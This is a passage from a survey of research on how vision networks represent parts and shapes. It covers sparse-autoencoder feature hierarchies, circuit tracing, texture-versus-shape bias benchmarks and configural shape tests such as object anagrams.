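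Their remedy, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), starts from the feature's activation and works back through the network to estimate how much each image patch contributed to it. The patches with the highest scores form the feature's effective receptive field. In a transformer, the ordinary receptive field is usually the whole image, but the effective one shows which patches most affected the feature in a particular image.

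Han and colleagues tested these estimates by starting with a blank image and restoring its patches one by one. The feature's activation returned faster when they started with the patches estimated to contribute most than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. This held across layers, and using the estimates helped slightly even for features that were active in the right place. Mostly blank images are unlike the network's training images, so the test may not reflect exactly how features behave in complete photographs.

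They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, mismatches between the active patches and the causal ones were rare and occurred only at the class token. By layer 22, about 14 per cent of features had a mismatch. This figure may underestimate the problem for part labels, because a feature could be active on the mouth and depend partly on it but also require the eyes.

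Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different labelling problem in a convolutional network that identifies aircraft. One feature responded mostly to rear landing gear, but "landing gear" would be too broad a label because the feature's strongest examples came only from Boeing 737s and sometimes showed the area around the engine. Sharma blurred the relevant patch in some tests and suppressed the feature in others, with random patches and random features as controls. The results of the two kinds of test can differ because a patch may contain useful evidence that affects the network's prediction through other features.

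Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much the mixing of information affects transformers that are supposed to explain their labels by parts, for example by assigning some of the evidence for a bird species to the head and some to the wing. When the researchers replaced a part with a plain average colour, existing classifiers still assigned that part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence. Nearly all of this remaining evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

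They then made the classifiers process each part with every other patch removed. On a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 33 points for the two least affected classifiers and by 82 points for the most affected. The unfamiliar input could explain some of this drop, but retraining the last layers on isolated parts recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Even classifiers designed to reason from parts can therefore depend heavily on what surrounds each part.

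### Hierarchies of learned concepts

Other researchers have looked for part-whole relations among the features. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP's patches and arranged its features into parents and children. To decide whether feature i is the parent of feature j, they calculate

C_ij = (total activation of j on patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j on all patches)

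Suppose "turtle shell" has activations of 5, 3 and 2 on three patches, and "turtle" is active on the first two. Then C = 8/10 = 0.8. If C is above a chosen threshold, "turtle" becomes a parent of "turtle shell". Wittenmayer and colleagues compute C over patches rather than whole images so that "field" doesn't become the parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields.

People rated most pairs from this hierarchy as mostly or fully related. For pairs with clear, related concepts, a language model judged that the hierarchy had parent and child the right way round about 80 per cent of the time. But the method doesn't distinguish parts from kinds. A shell is part of a turtle and a leatherback is a kind of turtle, and the formula can make either a child of "turtle".

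The formula also doesn't indicate which feature was computed first. If "turtle" is active on a patch that shows only shell, information about the rest of the animal may already have reached that patch.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, try to learn the links directly. They train one autoencoder on CLIP's patches and another on its vector for the whole image. A matrix C then predicts the image-level features from the patch-level ones:

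z_G ≈ ReLU(C z̄_L + b)

The vector z̄_L contains the activations of the patch features, pooled over the image, and b is an offset. Most entries of C are zero and none can be negative. A large entry means that a patch feature contributes strongly to predicting an image-level feature.

They compared the links with Part-ImageNet, a dataset that lists the parts of 11 broad categories, such as the head and wings of a bird. The learned links scored 0.893 on F1, which combines the share of links that are correct with the share of true links found. Links based on how often features appeared together scored 0.714.

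Some of this success comes from the last stage of training, which adjusts the patch features to make the image-level features easier to predict. This stage raised the share of true links found from 0.675 to 0.889, so the final hierarchy may fit the dataset better than CLIP's original features did. The dataset records that birds have wings, so a hierarchy can match it even if CLIP doesn't use wings to recognise birds.

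Benou and Riklin Raviv also suppressed individual part features inside the outlines of the parts. Suppressing "snake body" lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Suppressing the feature outside the part had much less effect, and suppressing random features had almost none. But they passed the change through C and then a classifier trained on the image-level features, without running CLIP again. The experiment shows that the added model depends on the link, but CLIP may compute the same image-level feature in another way. C also can't represent a car feature that weakens when the wheels are in the wrong place, because it works with pooled activations and has no negative entries.

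### Following the computation between layers

A transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a small number of features. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version for CLIP that predicts each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

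ŷ_j = Σ z_i W_i→j, summed over all layers i ≤ j

The term for layer i gives that layer's contribution to the output at layer j. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested these predictions by substituting them for the real MLP outputs. Before any replacement, one version of CLIP had an accuracy of 80.4 per cent on 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy was 80.9 per cent when they replaced every MLP output for the class token only, but 68.9 per cent when they also replaced the outputs for all patches. Replacing only the later layers lowered accuracy only slightly, so the drop came mainly from errors that started in the early patch computations and built up. Features for colours, edges and small parts would have to pass through these early layers.

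The class token drew on features from many layers, while each patch's MLP output depended mostly on features from the same layer. Only attention could relate a wheel to the window above it, and the transcoders don't model attention. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave both attention and the way simple concepts combine into complex ones to future work.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps more information about position. It traces circuits in Gemma 3 4B, which handles both images and text, and gives a feature a separate node at each position where it is active. Such a graph could in principle show a wheel feature below a window feature. However, the method holds the attention weights fixed while calculating the connections, so the graph shows what passed between two positions but not why attention connected them.

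### When a part causes the whole

Features can occur together as part and whole even when the network doesn't use the part to recognise the whole. For example, two networks might each have "shell" and "turtle" features that are both active in every photograph of a turtle. The first network could recognise turtles from their shells, while the second recognises them from their heads and uses that information to identify the shell. The features would occur together equally often in both networks, so the CFM formula could give both the same hierarchy. Suppressing "shell" would weaken "turtle" only in the first network.

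*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to trace how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger from a face and flames. In CLIP, the importance of a concrete concept in a circuit had an average correlation of only about 0.07 with how often it appeared alongside the abstract word in a large collection of training captions. This is some evidence that a circuit can differ from simple patterns of co-occurrence.

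Ding and colleagues also added noise to the most important features. Fairly strong noise in features that carried half of the traced contribution reduced the probability of the correct label about sevenfold. The same noise in random features had a far smaller effect, so the important features clearly influence the label. But flames are not part of anger in the way that whiskers are part of a cat, and the study also averaged activations over patches.

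The causality score in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer to testing whether circuits build objects from parts, because it measures how later features respond when earlier ones are suppressed. But the researchers suppressed all of a circuit's features in a layer together, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of a whisker feature on a cat-face feature. A direct test would suppress the whisker feature alone, run the rest of the network and measure the face feature. It would also need a method like CaFE to confirm that whiskers in the image activate the whisker feature. Otherwise, the experiment might only show that one face feature supports another.

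Tomczyk and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by building a classifier in which the evidence credited to a part can come only from that part. It processes each part separately, then considers parts in pairs, and adds up the scores. On average across 11 datasets, it was more accurate than the earlier part-based classifiers. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34 for the others.

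This classifier recognises objects from their parts but appears to ignore most of the parts' arrangement. Before it processes a part, it shifts the position information so that the part lies at the centre of the grid, and it also uses these centred parts to score pairs. Moving a bird's head to the other end of its body should therefore leave the scores unchanged, as long as the same parts are still identified.

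## Tests that set texture against shape

Tomczyk and colleagues' part-based classifier ignores most of the arrangement of the parts it recognises. A network from 2019 also ignores arrangement and uses much smaller pieces of the image, yet it classifies ordinary photographs surprisingly well. To test whether a classifier uses an object's shape, researchers have either altered images so that texture and shape conflict or removed one of the two. These two approaches have led to opposite headline conclusions about the same kind of network.

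### Labels from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 kernels replaced by 1 by 1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field. Each position in the last layer is computed from a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels across. The network scores each patch for every category and averages the scores over the image. The average does not depend on where each patch was, so BagNet cannot use any spatial arrangement wider than a patch.

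With 33-pixel patches, the network's top five predictions included the right label for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9 per cent.

BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch of an image, so Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on the cover. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet therefore detects more than texture, since a patch 33 pixels wide can hold a beak or an eye, and the network also uses context. But it can't take into account how the parts fit together, so a picture of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

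BagNet can label most of ImageNet correctly using only small patches. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work the same way by masking parts of the image. If hiding one patch lowers a BagNet's score by 2 and hiding a distant one lowers it by 3, hiding both lowers it by exactly 5. The effects also nearly added up in VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. They were less additive in deeper networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, so the parts of the image interacted.

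A unit that adds up evidence can still be sensitive to position. The invented car unit with position-dependent weights adds separate checks on windows and wheels. Hiding either the windows or the wheels lowers its response by 2, and hiding both lowers it by 4, but it stops responding when the windows and wheels swap places.

A second experiment tests arrangement more directly. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, which keeps an image's local features but loses their layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the images very hard to recognise. The test somewhat favours the network, because the program preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers. The result can't be extended to ResNet or DenseNet, because the program is known not to work well with their features.

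### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But a network trained on photographs might fail on drawings just because they are unfamiliar, so they wanted more natural-looking images that still separated texture from shape.

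The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 texture images. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture image for a bottle was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The study included only source images that all four of its networks labelled correctly.

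A style-transfer program then combined an object with a texture. The program adjusts an image until the deeper layers of a network respond to it much as they respond to the object. At the same time, it matches the image to a record of which units respond together in the texture image. That record sums over all positions, so it does not preserve where anything was. The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose two categories matched.

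Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 200 images, the texture in 600 and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 per cent, and the 400 other answers drop out.

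| | Shape bias (per cent) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, they still chose the shape quite often.

The networks preferred texture because of their training images, not their design. Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so local texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10 per cent of stylized images after being trained on them.

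### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design on three grounds.

Their first complaint is that the texture cue contains much more than texture. It keeps colour and pieces of outline, and a picture of many clocks contains clock faces. A network that labels the image "clock" may have recognised many small clocks, which would make it closer to a bag-of-parts detector than to a detector of surface pattern. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this and defined texture broadly enough to include such pictures, but many later references to "texture bias" suggest only surface patterns such as fur and brickwork.

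They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A network that pools evidence from all positions therefore gets more evidence of texture. Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiment supports this objection. When they filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks preferred texture less strongly. They considered those images harder to interpret, because texture and shape were less clearly distinct.

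The third objection is that the human participants may have been prompted to match shapes, because the icons they clicked on were silhouettes. None of these studies ran the same conflict images with words in place of icons, so the size of this effect is unknown. It seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 96 and 22 per cent.

Many of the images are also hard to interpret. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that when 22 people named both categories in cue-conflict images, they got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent. People's strong preference for shape must come partly from difficulty identifying the texture.

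### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, disrupts what they call global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, disrupts local shape as well. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

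Twenty people took part. The test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. They chose from an alphabetical grid of words, with an extra button for images they could not make out. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
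|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin, a later transformer | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed, but 28 per cent after fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They add that better training can greatly reduce this reliance on local shape, since the two ResNet-50s differ in training but share an architecture. CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

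### Does the conclusion hold?

The figure of 80 per cent is likely to be too high for photographs in general, because the test used the images that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, with others added by hand for a few categories. A photograph that a network labels with great confidence probably contains several cues to the same answer, so the network can lose one and still be right.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check. They ran the same kinds of suppression on ImageNet with all 1,000 categories and averaged the results by category. ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture and 24 per cent after fine shuffling. Part of the extra loss must come from the harder task, which includes distinguishing similar dog breeds. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of categories, so the ranking holds with a fairer choice of images.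 But the network also relies on texture, since it lost more than a third of its accuracy when surfaces were smoothed.

The alterations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of an image's texture, while fine shuffling left all of the texture but less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter would have lowered the networks' performance more, so the gap between 80 and 28 partly reflects the difference in strength.

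Shuffling also adds straight edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the grid lines over unshuffled photographs. On an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's score to 54 per cent, and full shuffling cut it to 7 per cent, so the added edges substantially lower this network's score but can't explain the whole drop. For ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent. Modern training often includes images with pieces cut out or pasted in, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could help a network cope with shuffled squares for reasons unrelated to shape.

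Their scoring rule matters less. They counted a network's answer only if it gave the category a probability above one half, a condition they did not apply to human participants. Counting the most probable category instead raises the standard ResNet-50's score after fine shuffling from 28 to 36 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2's from 65 to 75 per cent, almost the human figure.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Each measures a different one of the two kinds of reliance that Jiang and colleagues distinguish, and a network could classify every conflict image by its texture and still do fairly well when texture is removed. The "texture" in the conflict images also includes small pieces of objects, so some of what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

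### Outlines and surfaces in separate pictures

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the conflict test that presents shape and texture in separate pictures. Ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, appear as white contours on black. Ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object, without the outline. Each category has 300 source photographs.

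The 66 people who took this test correctly named 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. The researchers also measured agreement between participants using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |

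The benchmark scores a network separately on each cue, using its full ranking of labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

If the correct label comes first for one picture, second for another and fourth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. The older score, shape bias, is the same for a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures as for one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent, though the second makes far more use of both. Reporting the two sensitivities separately shows this difference.

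On this benchmark, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, so it uses texture and shape about equally. Its texture preference is 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Three OpenCLIP models and the DINOv2 models all show a clear preference for shape on this benchmark, but only one of the three OpenCLIP models shows it on the cue-conflict images.

The human figures show that people can recognise these pictures, which they often couldn't do with earlier ones, but not that the preference score measures what a network does with a photograph. Shape and texture now come from different categories, so the score compares how well a network recognises the outline of an hourglass with how well it recognises the surface of a coral. Neither result indicates which cue determines how the network labels a car. The researchers validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant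 to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference, which assumes that those methods work. They also chose categories in which one cue is especially distinctive, and the results became mixed when they added less distinctive ones.

### Learning to see like an infant

Newborn babies have blurred vision, poor sensitivity to contrast and little sense of colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that imitate these limits at first and gradually improve. They assembled measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and treated each pass through the training images as one to four months of life. Early images are blurred and nearly grey. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, a program splits each image into waves of light and dark of different widths, deletes the faintest and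 recombines the rest. The cut-off falls as the simulated age rises, so later images keep fainter waves.

A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, had a median shape bias of 0.34 across the 16 categories of cue-conflict images. Training with three versions of the developmental schedule gave 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. On ordinary photographs, the mildest version was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65 per cent against 63), while the middle one was about 4 points less accurate. Contrast had the largest effect. On its own, it raised the shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The faint waves in an image carry mostly surface detail and the strong ones carry the object's overall structure, so deleting the faint ones early in training makes the network learn mostly from structure.

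A shape bias of 0.90 is close to that of young children, but it was measured with the disputed conflict images. Lu and colleagues therefore added a harder test with 6,874 pictures. Each shows a scene, such as a forest or a market, whose elements together form the shape of something else, such as a bird or a guitar. The networks had to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the table shows how often each network chose the label of the hidden shape.

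| System | Hidden shape named (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 15.5 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
| ResNet-50, strongest developmental schedule | 36.2 |

The network trained on stylized images has one of the highest shape-bias scores of any network, but it rarely found the hidden shape. Its internal representations grouped the pictures by scene. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high shape bias doesn't necessarily mean a network processes shape.

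The figures for the three chatbots deserve less weight. All three are old models by the standards of late 2026. The paper says they were told to look for the shape, but the printed prompt contains only a request for the best ImageNet label, so "seashore" is a reasonable answer when the picture shows a seashore.

Shape bias can also change with the training objective. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design to predict labels and to model what images look like. Shape bias was highest when they mixed the two aims. They also cite a 2026 finding by Wolff and colleagues that filtering fine detail out of an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduces the shape bias of image-generating models. If so, a model may sometimes score higher only because fine texture is missing, not because it better represents how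 parts fit together.

### More shape is not always better

*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compares a standard network with one that relies more on shape because its kernels sample more widely spaced points. The second network did better on sketches (57.6 against 54.5 per cent) and silhouettes (95.0 against 92.9), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0 against 71.5). Many breeds have similar outlines but different coats, so texture is the right evidence for telling them apart.

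Categories differ in the same way within one network. In Burgert and colleagues' analysis of ImageNet, fine shuffling did unusually little harm to the recognition of zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls. A circuit for zebras may therefore mostly carry information about stripes, and it would be a mistake to generalise from it to a circuit for cars. Dogs' heads are a mixed case. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds, so information about fur is likely to be useful as well as information about eyes and snouts.

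### What this means for a circuit

GoogLeNet, which chose texture in 69 per cent of its decisions, has the same design as the network in which Olah and colleagues found the car and dog-head circuits. Both findings can be true because thousands of units contribute to the final label, which is all the score describes. One unit can respond to windows positioned above wheels while others respond to paint. The car unit might even contribute to a "texture" answer. If the texture image is a crowd of cars, some windows may still lie above some wheels after style transfer, and the unit would respond to them.

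Heavy reliance on local shape fits the circuits well. Wheels, windows, eyes and snouts are all local shapes, and cutting an image into 37-pixel squares cuts through many of them. A network built from real part detectors should do badly on these images, as the standard ResNet-50 did.

But a network that ignored arrangement would do badly too. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches has no information about how its patches are arranged. A patch of that size fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 of 37 positions across and 5 of 37 down, so about 2 per cent of patches stay whole when the image is cut into these squares. With the coarse grid of 75-pixel squares, about a third do. The BagNet would therefore probably show the pattern that Burgert and colleagues found, with a small loss from coarse shuffling and a large one from fine shuffling. They did not include a BagNet, which would have been a useful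 control.

Coarse shuffling comes closer to moving whole parts, but people kept 97 per cent of their accuracy on it. With 16 answers to choose from, one square containing a wheel is often enough to identify a car. A test that people pass this easily can't show whether a network is as sensitive to arrangement as people are. Doshi and colleagues' configural shape score avoids this problem by requiring different answers for different arrangements of the same patches.

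Researchers could still learn more about circuits from the altered images than they have so far. A circuit that Vi-CD extracts may keep only one of a network's routes to the label "cat", either the one that uses fur or the one that uses shape. On an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, the two routes should give different scores for "cat". If the full network's score drops sharply and the circuit's does not, the circuit has left out whatever made the network classify by the skin. Recording individual units on the same images would then show whether the part detectors had stopped responding, or whether they still responded to the eyes and ears but later layers gave more weight to the texture.

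## Tests of how parts are arranged

Coarse shuffling hardly affects people. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, however, Baker and Elder (2022) moved the parts of animals in a way that does confuse people. Doshi and colleagues' object anagrams go further, because the same pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

### Animals put back together wrongly

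Baker and Elder used animal silhouettes, which have no fur, eyes or background, so a correct answer has to come from the outline. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials* (Samet, 2025) describes how they cut each animal in half horizontally, turned one half to face the other way and rejoined the halves, so that a wolf's front legs might be under its tail. The new outline is still continuous, is about as complex as the original and keeps most of its local curves and corners. York University (2022) calls these images "Frankensteins".

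People recognised Frankensteins much less well than whole animals, while the convolutional networks did about equally well on both. The networks must have relied on local pieces of outline. YFile, the university's news site, reports that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help, and that no network could predict people's answers for individual images. Elder suggests that networks may need training on tasks beyond naming objects.

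In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already found the same pattern by disrupting the overall shape of silhouettes while keeping their local features. Human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The paper concludes that networks trained to recognise objects "do not appear to represent global shape at all". That was a fair conclusion about the networks of 2018, but some newer ones do much better on the anagrams.

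Samet's experiments suggest that people process local shape and configuration partly separately. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed a brief response to local shape at the back of the head and a more sustained response to configuration over the right temporal lobe.

Silhouettes have several limits as a test. Doshi and colleagues point out that reversing the lower half from left to right doesn't change a symmetrical animal, such as a frog seen from above. Samet, Kahlon and colleagues likewise report that the change has strong effects for some shapes and weak ones for others. Silhouettes also hide everything inside the outline, including the eyes and snouts that appear in the dog-head circuit.

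The scoring also fails to separate a network that ignores arrangement from one that detects the damage and still identifies the animal. The right answer for a Frankenstein wolf is still "wolf", so both networks get full marks. A clearer test would change the right answer when the arrangement changes.

### Sixteen pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. The two pictures in each pair use the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently in a 4 by 4 grid.

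They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by gradually removing noise, guided by a description. At each step, the model estimates what noise to remove to make the picture look like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and estimates what to remove to make the new arrangement look like an elephant. It moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement, combines the two estimates and removes that noise. After many steps, the same pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The descriptions also specify a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that fur and skin provide few clues to the animal.

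The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ [ f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂ ]

N is the number of pairs, f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the network's labels for the two pictures in a pair, and y₁ and y₂ are the right answers. The bracket equals 1 if both labels are right and 0 otherwise. A network that guesses at random among nine animals is right with probability 1/9 on each picture, so it gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 (about 1.2 per cent), or less than one pair in 72.

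A network that responded only to the pieces, wherever they were, would give both pictures the same label. It could get at most one right, so its CSS would be zero, which is worse than guessing.

Removing texture can raise a network's shape bias without improving its use of shape. In the earlier example, a network gave 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers. If training cuts the texture answers to 200 and the network gives other wrong answers instead, its shape bias rises from 25 to 50 per cent, although it recognises no more shapes than before. Avoiding a wrong answer does not raise the CSS. The network has to name both animals, and it can't use texture to tell them apart because both pictures have the same texture.

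Doshi and colleagues conclude that suppressing texture alone cannot raise the test score, which is true of a network that ignores arrangement but not of every network. Suppose the pieces add 3 to a network's score for "wolf" in any arrangement, and the arrangement adds 2 to the score for whichever animal the picture shows. On the elephant picture, "wolf" scores 3 and "elephant" scores 2, so the network fails the pair. If training removed the evidence from the pieces, the network would pass. Suppressing texture can therefore reveal an existing sensitivity to arrangement, but it can't create one.

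### Results for 86 networks

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, whose scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human level. The table gives some examples, with the number of pairs calculated from each percentage.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | CSS (per cent) | Pairs right, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
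| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | Not given | 16.7 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 75.0 | 77.8 | 56 |

The most useful comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 networks, which have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. One gets more than three times as many pairs right as the other, so ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. The comparison doesn't show that learning from text caused the difference, because the two networks also trained on different images.

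People saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score, which the paper shows only as a line on a chart. With 72 pairs, a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the large differences are reliable. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs, and the networks' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99.

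A network might score low because it recognises painted animals poorly, rather than because it ignores arrangement. A network that labelled each picture correctly 49 per cent of the time, independently of the other picture in the pair, would get both right in about 24 per cent of pairs, almost exactly the score of the label-trained ViT. Doshi and colleagues reply that low-scoring networks can label single pictures successfully. A network that relied on the pieces would give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it would help to know how often these networks do that.

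Their analysis of the networks' internal vectors gives better evidence. They compared the vectors for a wolf and an elephant made either from the same pieces or from different ones. In ResNet-50, shared pieces made the two vectors more alike in every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that also scored 77.8 per cent, shared pieces had the same effect in early layers but none by the last. In that layer, the vectors for two wolves made from different pieces were more alike than those for a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. Across all the networks, those with a higher CSS tended to show a weaker effect of shared pieces in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70). Unfamiliar paint alone would not produce this pattern.

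### Could the seams give the answer away?

Moving the pieces creates new combinations where they meet, and a network might recognise an animal from these seams without using the overall arrangement. BagNet provides a check because it can use only small patches of the image. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside it in 32 of 64 positions in each direction, and roughly three-quarters of BagNet's windows cross a seam. BagNet still got only four pairs right.

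Doshi and colleagues cropped the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which trims the pieces at the edge but not those in the middle. The two cropped pictures therefore don't contain exactly the same pixels. This difference is unlikely to have provided another local cue, because it didn't help BagNet.

These results rule out cues that fit within 33 pixels. A network with larger receptive fields might still recognise an elephant's head from four neighbouring pieces and ignore the rest of the animal. It would then be using how the pieces are arranged, but only in part of the object.

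### Why training for shape bias does little

Across the networks, the CSS and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version of shape bias that also rewards a network for naming more shapes correctly.

Three methods raised shape bias substantially but raised the CSS only slightly or not at all. The first trains the network on stylized images. The second, adversarial training, uses training images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network. The third keeps only the most active units in each layer and silences the rest.

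This makes sense if the methods discourage networks from using texture but don't reward them for using overall arrangement. A stylized cat still has the outline of an ear, and a network can learn to recognise just the ear. Doshi and colleagues also mapped the pixels that most affected the output of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, and found that they often formed small, richly textured fragments.

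Ordinary networks' shape-bias scores rose without further training when the researchers removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and left it inside the object. The increase was about as large as the one stylized training had produced on the original images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to the background texture.

Doshi and colleagues think the training objective matters most. DINOv2 trains one copy of the network, given small crops of an image, to match the output of another copy given much more of the image. To do this, the first copy has to relate a detail to the whole. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since a caption describes the whole image.

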